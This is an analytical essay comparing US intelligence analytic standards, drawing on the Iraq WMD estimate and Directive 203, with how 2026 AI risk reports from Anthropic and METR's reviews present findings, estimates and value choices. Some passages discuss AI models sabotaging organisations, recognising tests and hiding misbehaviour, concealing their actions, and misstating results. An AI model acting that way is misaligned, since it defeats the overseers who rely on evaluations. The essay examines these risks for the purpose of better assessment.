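In October 2002, before the invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies set out their common view of the country's weapons in a National Intelligence Estimate. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They also judged that it had biological weapons and had resumed making chemical weapons, of which it probably held up to 500 metric tons. After the invasion, American investigators found no substantial stockpiles and no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive the nuclear programme after 1991. The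 WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), written by a panel that reported to President Bush, concludes that the agencies had been right about little except the range of Iraq's missiles.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) criticizes analysts for presenting their judgments as facts. It accepts that it was reasonable to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons before and had lied to inspectors. Analysts knew that Iraq had possessed such weapons before 1991, had not accounted for all of them and was trying to buy equipment that could make more. They did not know whether any weapons were left, but they wrote that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons".

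The claim about the chemical stockpile shows how this happened. Analysts regarded a certain kind of tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons. They inferred from the trucks that Iraq had been moving chemical munitions between depots in the spring of 2002, and from those movements that Iraq had added much of its stockpile within the past year. Readers of the estimate saw the conclusion but not the steps that led to it. The committee calls this kind of reasoning "layering", which means building one judgment on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. If each of the three steps had a 70% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were right, all three would be right only about 34% of the time.

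After the war, the agency that interprets satellite images decided that the trucks had probably been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work. Part of the apparent increase in activity may also have come from the Americans themselves. According to the WMD Commission, they more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites from 2001 to 2002, and the analysts did not realise how much it had grown. (An AI developer that doubles its testing will similarly record more incidents, even if the model has not changed.)

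Most agencies also believed that Iraq wanted certain high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as tubes in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. They treated evidence against their theory as proof of Iraqi deception, so almost nothing could have changed their minds.

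The estimate did contain caveats. On page 13, it acknowledged that analysts knew even less about Iraq's current nuclear programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War, but only after twice stating that Iraq was rebuilding it. The analysts had also leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, but they did not tell readers they had done so. By contrast, the CIA openly described its approach as aggressive when it wrote about possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

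### What Directive 203 requires

In 2004 Congress passed a law calling for common standards of analysis. ODNI first issued them as Directive 203 in 2007 and revised them in 2015. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all the available intelligence. It must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards for reasoning and writing. One of these contains the seven probability bands and the rule on stating confidence. The third most directly addresses what went wrong over Iraq.

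Under this standard, analysts must clearly distinguish the intelligence they receive from their own assumptions and judgments. ODNI defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and says they affect how analysts interpret the intelligence. It defines judgments as "conclusions based on underlying intelligence information, analysis, and assumptions".

Nobody could list every assumption, so analysts have to state one explicitly only if it is the linchpin of an argument or bridges an important gap in the information. They must then explain what would follow for the judgment if the assumption were wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators, meaning things that would alter the judgment if somebody detected them. The claim about the chemical stockpile might have looked like this:

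| Element | The chemical stockpile |
|---|---|
| Information | In spring 2002, satellites photographed tanker trucks and other activity at ammunition depots |
| Linchpin assumption | Trucks of this kind indicate chemical weapons |
| Judgment | Iraq has added much of its stockpile in the past year |
| If the assumption is wrong | The images show ordinary military supply work and are no evidence of new production |
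| Indicator | The same trucks appear at depots that hold only conventional weapons |

The judgment looks much weaker when it is set out like this, and a reader can see what to ask next. In the payments memo, the linchpin is the assumed error rate, and the number of errors staff catch in the first month would be an indicator.

The same sentence can be a judgment in one document and an assumption in the next. An analyst concludes from photographs that the trucks indicate chemical weapons, a colleague uses this conclusion as a premise, and by the third document it looks like background knowledge. To meet the standard, the third author has to trace the claim back to the photographs. People also cannot state assumptions they have not noticed, even if the standard requires it. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the agencies were so sure Iraq had active weapons programmes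 that they never used their own formal procedures for challenging assumptions.

The third standard has no category for value choices such as "the risk is acceptable." That statement is neither information nor a judgment in ODNI's sense, since no intelligence could show it to be true. The directive covers such statements separately, in its rules on politics and policy.

### Sources, alternatives and difficult judgments

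Analysts must describe whatever affects the quality of their sources, including a source's access, motives and possible bias. ODNI also strongly encourages a short summary of which sources matter most to the main judgments. In 2002 such a summary would have shown that virtually everything the agencies had on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball. He had made it up. The WMD Commission also reported that analysts often could not tell from CIA reports whether several similar accounts came from several people or from one person repeating a story. Similarly, five AI safety briefings that cite the same developer's test have only one source.

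Analysts must also assess plausible alternative explanations, particularly when a judgment is very uncertain or when an unlikely event would have a large impact. The officials who produced the Iraq estimate did not send it to outside reviewers. One of them later told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that nobody held a different view, so outsiders would have been an "amen chorus". But the estimate contained dissents from the State Department's intelligence bureau, the Department of Energy and the Air Force, and these were somewhat closer to the truth.

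When a major judgment differs from an earlier one, analysts have to explain which new information or reasoning changed it. If AI developers followed the same rule, a reader who saw a risk rated "very low" in one report and "low" in the next would know whether the evidence had changed or only the wording.

Analysts must also not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the chance of being wrong. This rules out hedging a claim until it is useless, such as by putting an error rate "between 0 and 100%". According to War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition*, the Defense Intelligence Agency has stricter rules. Its analysts must write "likely" rather than "more likely", and assess events and behaviour rather than beliefs. Both rules would suit AI advice. An agent that is "less likely" than the last one to misdirect payments may still do so every day. Testers can also count an agent's actions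 much more easily than they can establish its goals.

### Implications without advocacy

ODNI forbids analysts to shape an assessment to promote a policy or to let a preference for a policy influence their judgment. But it also requires them to address the implications of what they report, including "factors affecting opportunities for action". An analyst can therefore say what would probably happen if the government did something, but not whether the government should do it. In the payments case, an adviser could write that requiring a person to approve every payment over £500 would prevent most large losses and delay a tenth of claims by two days. The minister would then decide whether preventing those losses justifies the delay.

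Neil Wiley, then chairman of the National Intelligence Council, called the intelligence agencies "outcome agnostic" at a conference that ODNI sponsored. He explained that analysts care about world events but aim to inform decisions, not to steer them. CENTRA Technology's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020) records the discussion.

Some critics worry that this detachment makes analysis irrelevant. The Cipher Brief's *case for analytic tradecraft reform*, an opinion piece, points out that relevance to the decision-maker comes fifth among the nine tradecraft standards, on the sixth page of an eight-page document. It warns that following the standards could become a bureaucratic performance. The concern has some merit, because an analyst who is nervous about seeming to recommend anything may describe a danger without explaining what could be done about it. But that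 would breach the directive, which requires analysts to address implications. The opinion piece also defends objectivity as part of what distinguishes government analysts from the many firms now selling analysis, and calls for closer contact between analysts and officials.

Another criticism is that better analysis does not help if officials misuse it. War on the Rocks' *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* argues that even a precise and unbiased product "cannot save intelligence from decision-makers". Iraq also supports this view. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that officials' public statements left out caveats and probabilities that were in the intelligence assessments. When a colleague raised doubts about Curveball, a CIA manager replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". Both inquiries found no evidence that political pressure had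 changed the analysts' judgments. But the analysts leaned towards the worst case because they expected a war, so policy can influence analysis even when nobody applies pressure.

No analytic standard can stop a minister from ignoring analysts. But when caveats are written down, others can later prove that somebody removed them, as the Carnegie Endowment has done. The caveats also have to be prominent. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Smith (1969) points out that the September 1962 estimate on Soviet missiles in Cuba was full of doubts and contained no outright statement that the missiles were improbable. Yet Robert Kennedy remembered it as advising the president "without reservation" that they would not come. Smith concedes that Kennedy was not altogether wrong, because the estimate as a whole left that impression.

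### Evidence on whether the standards work

ODNI staff rate intelligence reports against the tradecraft standards on a scale from "poor" to "excellent". *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) identifies three assumptions behind this system: that different raters will give a report similar scores, that high scores reflect good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. The paper tests the first two in a pair of experiments.

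The raters were postgraduate students in London with no experience of intelligence work. They scored other people's reports on invented intelligence problems. The scale covered eight of the nine standards, leaving out the one on changes of view because the invented problems had no earlier reports to compare against.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 41 | 36 |
| Reports | 27 | 13 |
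| Preparation | About 30 minutes reading the criteria | The same, plus 45 minutes scoring a practice report in small groups |
| Agreement among raters | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with expert ratings | 0.29 | 0.61 |

The measure of agreement compares how much raters differ over the same report with how much scores vary overall. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually call anything below 0.4 poor and anything above 0.6 good. The raters' agreement was poor without practice and good after less than an hour of it. After practice, their scores were also much closer to the experts' scores.

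This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The figure of 0.61 comes from only ten reports, and its 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to 0.89. Students who practised together also scored the same report, so they may have agreed because they had just settled on a reading of the criteria that another group might not share. The "experts" belonged to the project that had built the platform used to write the reports.

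The choice of reports could also have exaggerated the improvement. Marcoci and colleagues picked the 13 that had produced the least agreement the first time, and unusually bad results tend to improve by chance when someone repeats a test. But this probably explains little of the change. In the first experiment, two raters of the same report differed by an average of 5.4 points out of 24 across all reports, and by 5.6 for those 13. After practice, the difference was 4.1.

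Practice made raters more consistent about how well a report expressed uncertainty, considered alternatives, addressed implications and used visual material, but they still disagreed considerably about its sources, its logic and the accuracy of its judgments. Agreement did not clearly improve on the criterion of separating information from assumptions and judgments. Scores from a single rater also remained unreliable, so Marcoci and colleagues recommend that teams do the rating. Van Gelder, a member of the same research group, reports that in a later study by the group, agreement was again poor for single raters but reasonable when the researchers combined the scores of three people working independently.

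The raters in that later study felt the scale encouraged box-ticking. Van Gelder uses the third standard as an example. To judge whether an author has properly separated information from assumptions, a rater has to work out what the assumptions are, which is hard. A tired rater may check only that the report has a passage about assumptions. An AI developer could satisfy such a rater with a long list of harmless assumptions that omits the one the conclusion depends on.

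Adding up the scores is also a problem because a report with terrible logic and full marks for everything else would get 21 points out of 24. Van Gelder prefers a rule that a report can count as excellent only if its reasoning is excellent. When Marcoci and colleagues tried a scoring system that gave more weight to evidence and reasoning, agreement after practice was 0.49 instead of 0.61.

Neither study tested the third assumption, so they don't show whether reports that meet the standards are more often right. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the first version of the directive, said in 2008 that data on thousands of reports showed that "we're getting better", but such ratings show only that analysts are getting better at meeting the standards. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers have described the belief that meeting the standards will improve accuracy as a "massive institutional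 bet".

Australia's Office of National Intelligence reviews its main judgments twice a year, checking whether they still hold after a year and how well the reports met its standards. With enough reports, comparing the two could help show whether judgments hold up better when reports meet the standards. However, the reviews take a lot of time that analysts cannot then spend on new work.

### Repeatable tests and suspicious evaluators

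AI evaluators have a large advantage over intelligence analysts, because they can often repeat an observation. American analysts never had direct access to Curveball, and nobody could go back to the spring of 2002 and photograph the depots from a better angle. Evaluators can give the payments agent the same 300 claims again, or change one detail and see what happens.

Evaluators can therefore check many assumptions that an intelligence analyst could only state, such as whether announcing a test changes the agent's behaviour. A standard for AI should go further than Directive 203 by requiring authors to explain why nobody has run a feasible test of an important assumption they rely on. However, repeating a test requires access to the same version of the model and the same tools, and a flawed grader will make the same mistakes the second time.

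Models that recognise tests create a problem much like the one with the aluminium tubes. An evaluator who believes an agent is dangerous will see misbehaviour in a test as confirmation, but may conclude from good behaviour that the agent noticed the test and hid its real tendencies. This suspicion has some basis, since models do recognise tests, just as Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme before 1991. But an evaluator who reasons this way about every result can never discover that the agent is safe.

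The evaluator could apply the duty to name indicators by writing down, before testing, which results would reduce the suspicion, such as finding the same rate of misconduct in obvious tests and in replayed conversations with real users. A developer that presumes its model is safe should likewise name the results that would worry it.

### Developers who assess their own models

In 2002 the CIA ran its own tests on tubes like those Iraq wanted, without inviting the nuclear experts at the Department of Energy. An analyst told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the CIA had paid for the tests and was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". The analysts had a theory to defend. A developer testing its own model may have one too, along with a launch date and a lot of revenue at stake.

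The rule against advocacy is hard to apply to an AI developer. The rule depends on one group assessing the danger and another deciding what to do, but a developer does both when it considers whether to release a model. It can give the two jobs to different staff, but they have the same employer. Independent evaluators are in a position closer to an intelligence analyst's, though many depend on the developer for access.

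The sourcing standard is easier to transfer. An adviser who relies on a developer's results can describe the developer like any other source, noting its excellent access to the model and its strong interest in how the results look. That interest is a good reason to say which results somebody else has reproduced. It doesn't make the results false, and a minister would be unwise to ignore the people who know most about the model.

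### Enforcement and track records

ODNI and the intelligence agencies enforce Directive 203. ODNI requires annual training for analysts. Each agency reviews its own reports, and ODNI reviews reports from across the agencies and prepares findings for Congress. An ombuds office hears confidential complaints from analysts who think politics has distorted their work. No common body does this for AI developers, independent evaluators and government testers.

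Britain set common standards with much less formal authority. At the conference CENTRA Technology recorded, a British official explained that a single paragraph defines the role of the office responsible for the profession. By 2018 about a dozen organisations, with roughly 1,200 analysts, had agreed on standards the office established. Boards of senior people from these organisations review one another's reports. AI evaluators could try something similar without waiting for a law, although, unlike the British organisations, they compete for customers. A department could also copy part of the system on its own by having three officials practise on an old assessment together, then separately rate each new one before it reaches the minister.

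The practice of measuring a track record is harder to copy. Smith, who helped write the American intelligence estimates of the 1950s and 1960s, tried to calculate how often they had been right but gave up. The estimates contained at least 25,000 judgments, most of them so easy that a high score would have meant little. Many others predicted what would happen if the United States took actions it never took, so they could not be checked.

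AI advice has the same problem. If an adviser warns that the agent may empty an account, and the minister responds by requiring a person to approve large payments, nobody will find out what the agent would have done without the approvals. Estimates of rare disasters are even harder to test because, as with Weinberg's reactor accidents, too few occur.

Forecasts of common problems, such as how often a new model will misstate its results once people are using it, are much easier to check. Developers and evaluators should record such forecasts and publish how they turned out. But Smith's objection to easy judgments still applies, because an adviser who predicts ordinary payment errors well may be no better than anyone else at estimating the chance of a disaster.

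## How the AI risk reports of 2026 present findings, estimates and choices

AI developers have no equivalent of Directive 203, but some now publish long reports on how dangerous they think their systems are. Anthropic published two in 2026, and METR reviewed parts of both, so outsiders can compare the wording with at least some of the evidence behind it. This scrutiny partly penalises candour, since critics cannot check a company that publishes nothing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises the second report at length but is grateful that Anthropic voluntarily disclosed so much, some of it alarming.

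### Four ratings and a cost-benefit test

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, by which the company means the most severe harms AI might do, such as threats to human existence. It has four ratings.

| Risk | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Very low |
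| AI helps people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| AI helps people make new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

The executive summary gives no probability for any of them. It makes clear that Anthropic worries most about new weapons, but not whether "very low" is nearer to one in a thousand or one in a million, or over what period. Calling a risk "not negligible" is also partly a value choice, because people who agree on its probability may disagree about whether it is small enough to ignore.

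In a footnote, Anthropic gives priority to kinds of sabotage that could greatly raise the chance of a global catastrophe, for example by half or more. The footnote doesn't give the starting chance, so the size of the increase is unclear. An increase of half would raise a 1% chance to 1.5% and a 10% chance to 15%.

Much of the wording around the ratings is careful. Anthropic writes that "evaluations show" Claude Opus 4.6 can do long software tasks to a high standard, but that "we think" it is far from being able to automate research fully. Kent's briefing officer made a similar distinction when he gave the length of the runway as a fact and the purpose of the airfield as a judgment. Anthropic also commits to assessing both how much danger it adds to what other developers already pose and how much there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second measure prevents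 it from dismissing a risk because a competitor's model is equally dangerous.

Just below the ratings in the "Executive summary of findings", Anthropic says it believes its AI work to date passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because this work keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. Elsewhere it lists some of them, such as making safety practices practical and informing the world about AI.

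This conclusion depends on an estimate and a value judgment, so it isn't a finding. The estimate concerns what would happen if Anthropic stopped, since less careful rivals might take its customers or the whole industry might slow down. The value judgment is how heavily the benefits should count against a risk that falls on everyone, including people who will never use the product. Without probabilities, nobody outside the company can repeat the test, even using Anthropic's own values. A "very low" risk might mean a chance of 1 in 1,000 or one in a million. If a catastrophe would do £10 trillion of damage, the expected loss is £10 billion in the first case and £10 million in the second.

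### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers the company's models as of 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for "misalignment in high-stakes settings", which replaced February's sabotage category.

The argument has the same structure as the calculation for the payments agent. Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and how much of that harm would go unprevented. The headings describe these factors in words rather than numbers, so they cannot be multiplied as they were for the payments agent.

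For example, Anthropic considers severe, widespread and unknown misalignment "very unlikely" and the catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Under Directive 203, "very unlikely" means 5–20%. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, there is a 2–8% chance that such misalignment exists and nobody prevents the harm. This doesn't allow for the possibility that the misalignment would do little harm anyway. Anthropic presumably meant a much lower probability, but a government analyst trained on the directive could reasonably read the words this way.

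Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four arguments, though it concludes from two of them only that such misalignment is "unlikely" and from the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely". This reasoning can be sound if the arguments are independent enough. Suppose someone starts at 50%, and either of the stronger arguments alone would lower that to 20% and either of the weaker ones to 30%. All four together would lower it to about 1% if they are independent, but only to about 20% if they all draw on the same evidence.

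Anthropic's claims aren't fully independent, because the company assumes throughout that its models have little ability to conceal what they are doing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were false. That makes it a linchpin assumption. Anthropic deserves credit for stating it and saying what depends on it, as Directive 203 would require.

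Anthropic's explanation for the new rating, as Mowshowitz quotes it, is that the claims imply a "very low" risk but that the company chose "low" in "an abundance of caution" and "due to increased uncertainty". No new finding had raised the estimate. Taken at face value, this means that Anthropic's estimate of the likelihood stayed the same and its confidence fell. In February it had called the risk from new weapons low "but with substantial uncertainty", and it could similarly have called the risk from misalignment "very low, but with more uncertainty than in February".

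Lower confidence can also raise the overall likelihood, as it did for the payments agent when the adviser was not fully sure of the assumed error rate. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if Anthropic's claims are right and 1 in 10 if they are wrong. If the company was 99.9% sure of them in February, the overall chance was about 0.02%. If it was only 99% sure by August, the chance was about 0.11%, more than five times as high, even though nothing had gone wrong. If Anthropic reasoned this way, "low" was its new estimate, and reaching it required no special caution.

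The phrase "an abundance of caution" suggests that Anthropic also thought understating the risk would be worse than overstating it. That is a reasonable value choice, and the company made a similar one when it treated a biological threshold as crossed. But readers now have a single word and can't tell how much it reflects likelihood, confidence or caution.

Mowshowitz also finds a simpler reason for the rating. Anthropic separately describes the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The overall risk cannot be lower than any part of it, so the overall rating could not have been "very low", whatever the company thought about uncertainty.

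The category had also changed. In February, it included innocent mistakes by a model in high-stakes situations. The August version, by Mowshowitz's account, excludes honest mistakes. It also covers more capable models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Because the rating rose even though the category had narrowed, the change from "very low" to "low" may understate how much Anthropic's view of its models had shifted.

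By contrast, Anthropic revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering a problem with one of its own safeguards, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), written for people who work in cybersecurity. An official reading about that change should ask whether Anthropic has fixed the problem. With misalignment there was no particular problem to fix, so the better question is what evidence would restore the company's confidence.

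Small differences in wording are also easy to miss. The same blog post says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but February's table listed it as "very low". The mistake is understandable because Anthropic's February summary described all four risks together as low.

### Agreeing with a conclusion and rejecting the case for it

In May, METR published its review of the February report's section on automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low but considered the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on that evidence.

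Part of the case was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse choice of answers, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR considered the survey little evidence about the overall risk. Even if ten people all gave the same answer, about a quarter of all staff could still disagree, by the calculation used for the 300 test runs.

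METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. Within months, this became the main question in dispute.

METR agreed with the rating because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research by itself, and nobody had publicly reported using the model to automate a whole field. An official told only that an independent evaluator had "agreed with Anthropic" would probably assume that the company's argument had persuaded the evaluator.

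Anthropic planned to revise its report in response, so METR wrote two reviews, one of the original text and one of the expected changes. It recommended that readers use the first. This is good practice because a review of the corrected version alone would hide what needed correcting. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the survey.

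The August report got a similar response from three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

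How long a low risk rating stays valid depends on the reason for it. If the risk is low because a model is well aligned, a more capable model trained in the same way might also be safe. If it is low because the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, every improvement in capability weakens the argument, and METR estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A department that records only that the risk is low and that METR agrees will not know when to review the rating.

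### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company can meet it in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" progress in AI capabilities at twice the earlier pace. The second way also requires that automated research plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

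In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to a news report on Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic was less confident about this than in earlier reports, partly because models had begun to saturate its most concrete tests.

The private version was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

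The estimate of 1.97 is just below the threshold of 2. If the typical error in such an estimate were 0.3, the chance that the true factor exceeded 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce that chance somewhat. A public reader could not have known that the company was so close to its threshold, and could easily have assumed a factor of 1.2.

The public wording was not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. But Anthropic publicly reported only which side of the threshold it thought it was on, without saying how far away the threshold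 was. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

### What METR measured and what it guessed

METR published its own study of the question on the same day in November. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

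The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

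A factor of 1.1 means that progress has hardly accelerated, and a factor of 2.9 means that its pace has almost tripled. The scores are measurements, but any answer to whether the pace has doubled is an estimate, because it depends on an assumption about what a point on the scale represents.

The factor also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that it was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document, and says it rose to 1.9 because the company included recent models it had not released. Including every developer's models lowers it to 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the later increase, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

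A single index can also fail to measure what matters most for this question. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the same index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

METR also drew on its interviews and internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on "well-specified" tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and results that software can grade. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR correctly presents this estimate as an analytic judgment.

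METR had less evidence for its explanation of the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. The experiment that could settle the question would require comparing Anthropic with an otherwise identical company whose researchers worked without AI.

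The 80% figure also shows how much depends on the definition of the threshold. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of roughly 1.8. That is less than a doubling, but it could still meet the policy's threshold, which requires AI to account for only a substantial part of the doubling. More evidence about Anthropic would not resolve this difference between the two definitions.

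### Twice as fast, or twelve times?

Officials will also see much larger numbers. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The polls also measure productivity rather than the pace of progress, and the policy explicitly distinguishes doubling researchers' productivity from doubling that pace.

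Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to connect the two figures. Better AI comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two or three times as fast as they used to for overall progress to double. Finding better methods requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, and computing power for experiments has not increased to match, the improvement in methods grows only with the square root of the extra work:

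$$s = L^{1/2}, \quad\text{so}\quad L = s^2.$$

Here $s$ is how much faster methods improve and $L$ is how much more work the researchers get done. With $s$ between 2 and 3, $L$ is between 4 and 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and notes that this is surprisingly close to what the staff reported.

The agreement is interesting, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the exponent. $L$ would be about 3 to 5 if researchers' work counted for two-thirds instead of half, and 8 to 27 if it counted for one-third. An adviser who quotes "12 times" to a minister should at least say what is 12 times faster, because nobody in this dispute thinks Anthropic's models are improving at 12 times their earlier pace.

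### Conclusions without the evidence

METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and indicate where a redaction mattered. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to combine it.

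Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a serious concern, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research might increase the risk METR was studying. But the same information is commercially valuable, so Anthropic also had a business reason to withhold it. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged both points and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

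Whether or not the redactions are justified, they limit what an official can check. The public can examine the benchmark analysis but has to take METR's word for much of the rest. METR thought readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The study is still quite useful as testimony from a competent group that was not paid for the conclusion. An adviser should present it as testimony, not as a measurement showing that progress had doubled.

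### A threshold met by expectation

On 2 November, Anthropic warned in a document for investors ahead of its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's study appeared on 5 November. The next day, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the redacted evidence.

On 10 November, Anthropic amended the document to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other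 where research is heading. Officials who read only one statement would have come away with nearly opposite impressions, depending on which one they read.

There is a good argument for letting a company declare a threshold met based on what it expects. Benchmarks measure a model only after the research behind it has finished, so they reveal an acceleration months late. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A company that waited to observe an acceleration would apply precautions late, perhaps when they mattered most.

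Expectations are much harder for outsiders to check than observations. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the things the redactions prevented it from discussing. If progress in 2027 is slower than Anthropic privately expected, outsiders will not be able to tell that the forecast was wrong.

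Anthropic's announcement combined a forecast with a rule about what to do with forecasts, though calling it a "determination" makes it sound like the result of a test. The rule was a value choice, which Anthropic had made when it wrote "or expect" into its policy. The other steps in the dispute can be sorted in the same way.

| Step | Kind | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models got certain scores on a set of benchmarks | Measurement | An error in the testing |
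| Progress is about twice as fast as before | Estimate | A different assumption about difficulty, or results on messier work |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Estimate | Comparisons with teams that use less AI |
| A factor of two is the point at which to act, and expecting it is enough | Choice | A revision of the policy |
| Future models will sustain a doubled pace | Estimate | Those models' results |
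| The public may not see most of the evidence | Choice | Anthropic, or a legislature that demands disclosure |

Anthropic both applies the policy and can revise it, and it had updated the definition of this threshold shortly before the August report. Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects that a developer whose model crossed one in a way that seemed harmless would change the definition or find a way to ignore it. He accepts that developers must sometimes relax their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but he wants them to need much stronger reasons when a release is pending. In this case Anthropic could have disputed the definition, but it declared the threshold met. However, it announced this in a document for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website.

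Meeting the threshold did not settle what to do next, and Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". The policy includes plans for the company itself, such as keeping more thorough records and assessing its models' alignment more systematically. It also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This was also a value choice, because someone who accepted all of METR's figures might still have continued to release models because they thought the public benefited, or might have stopped training new ones altogether.

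### Developers' reports and international surveys

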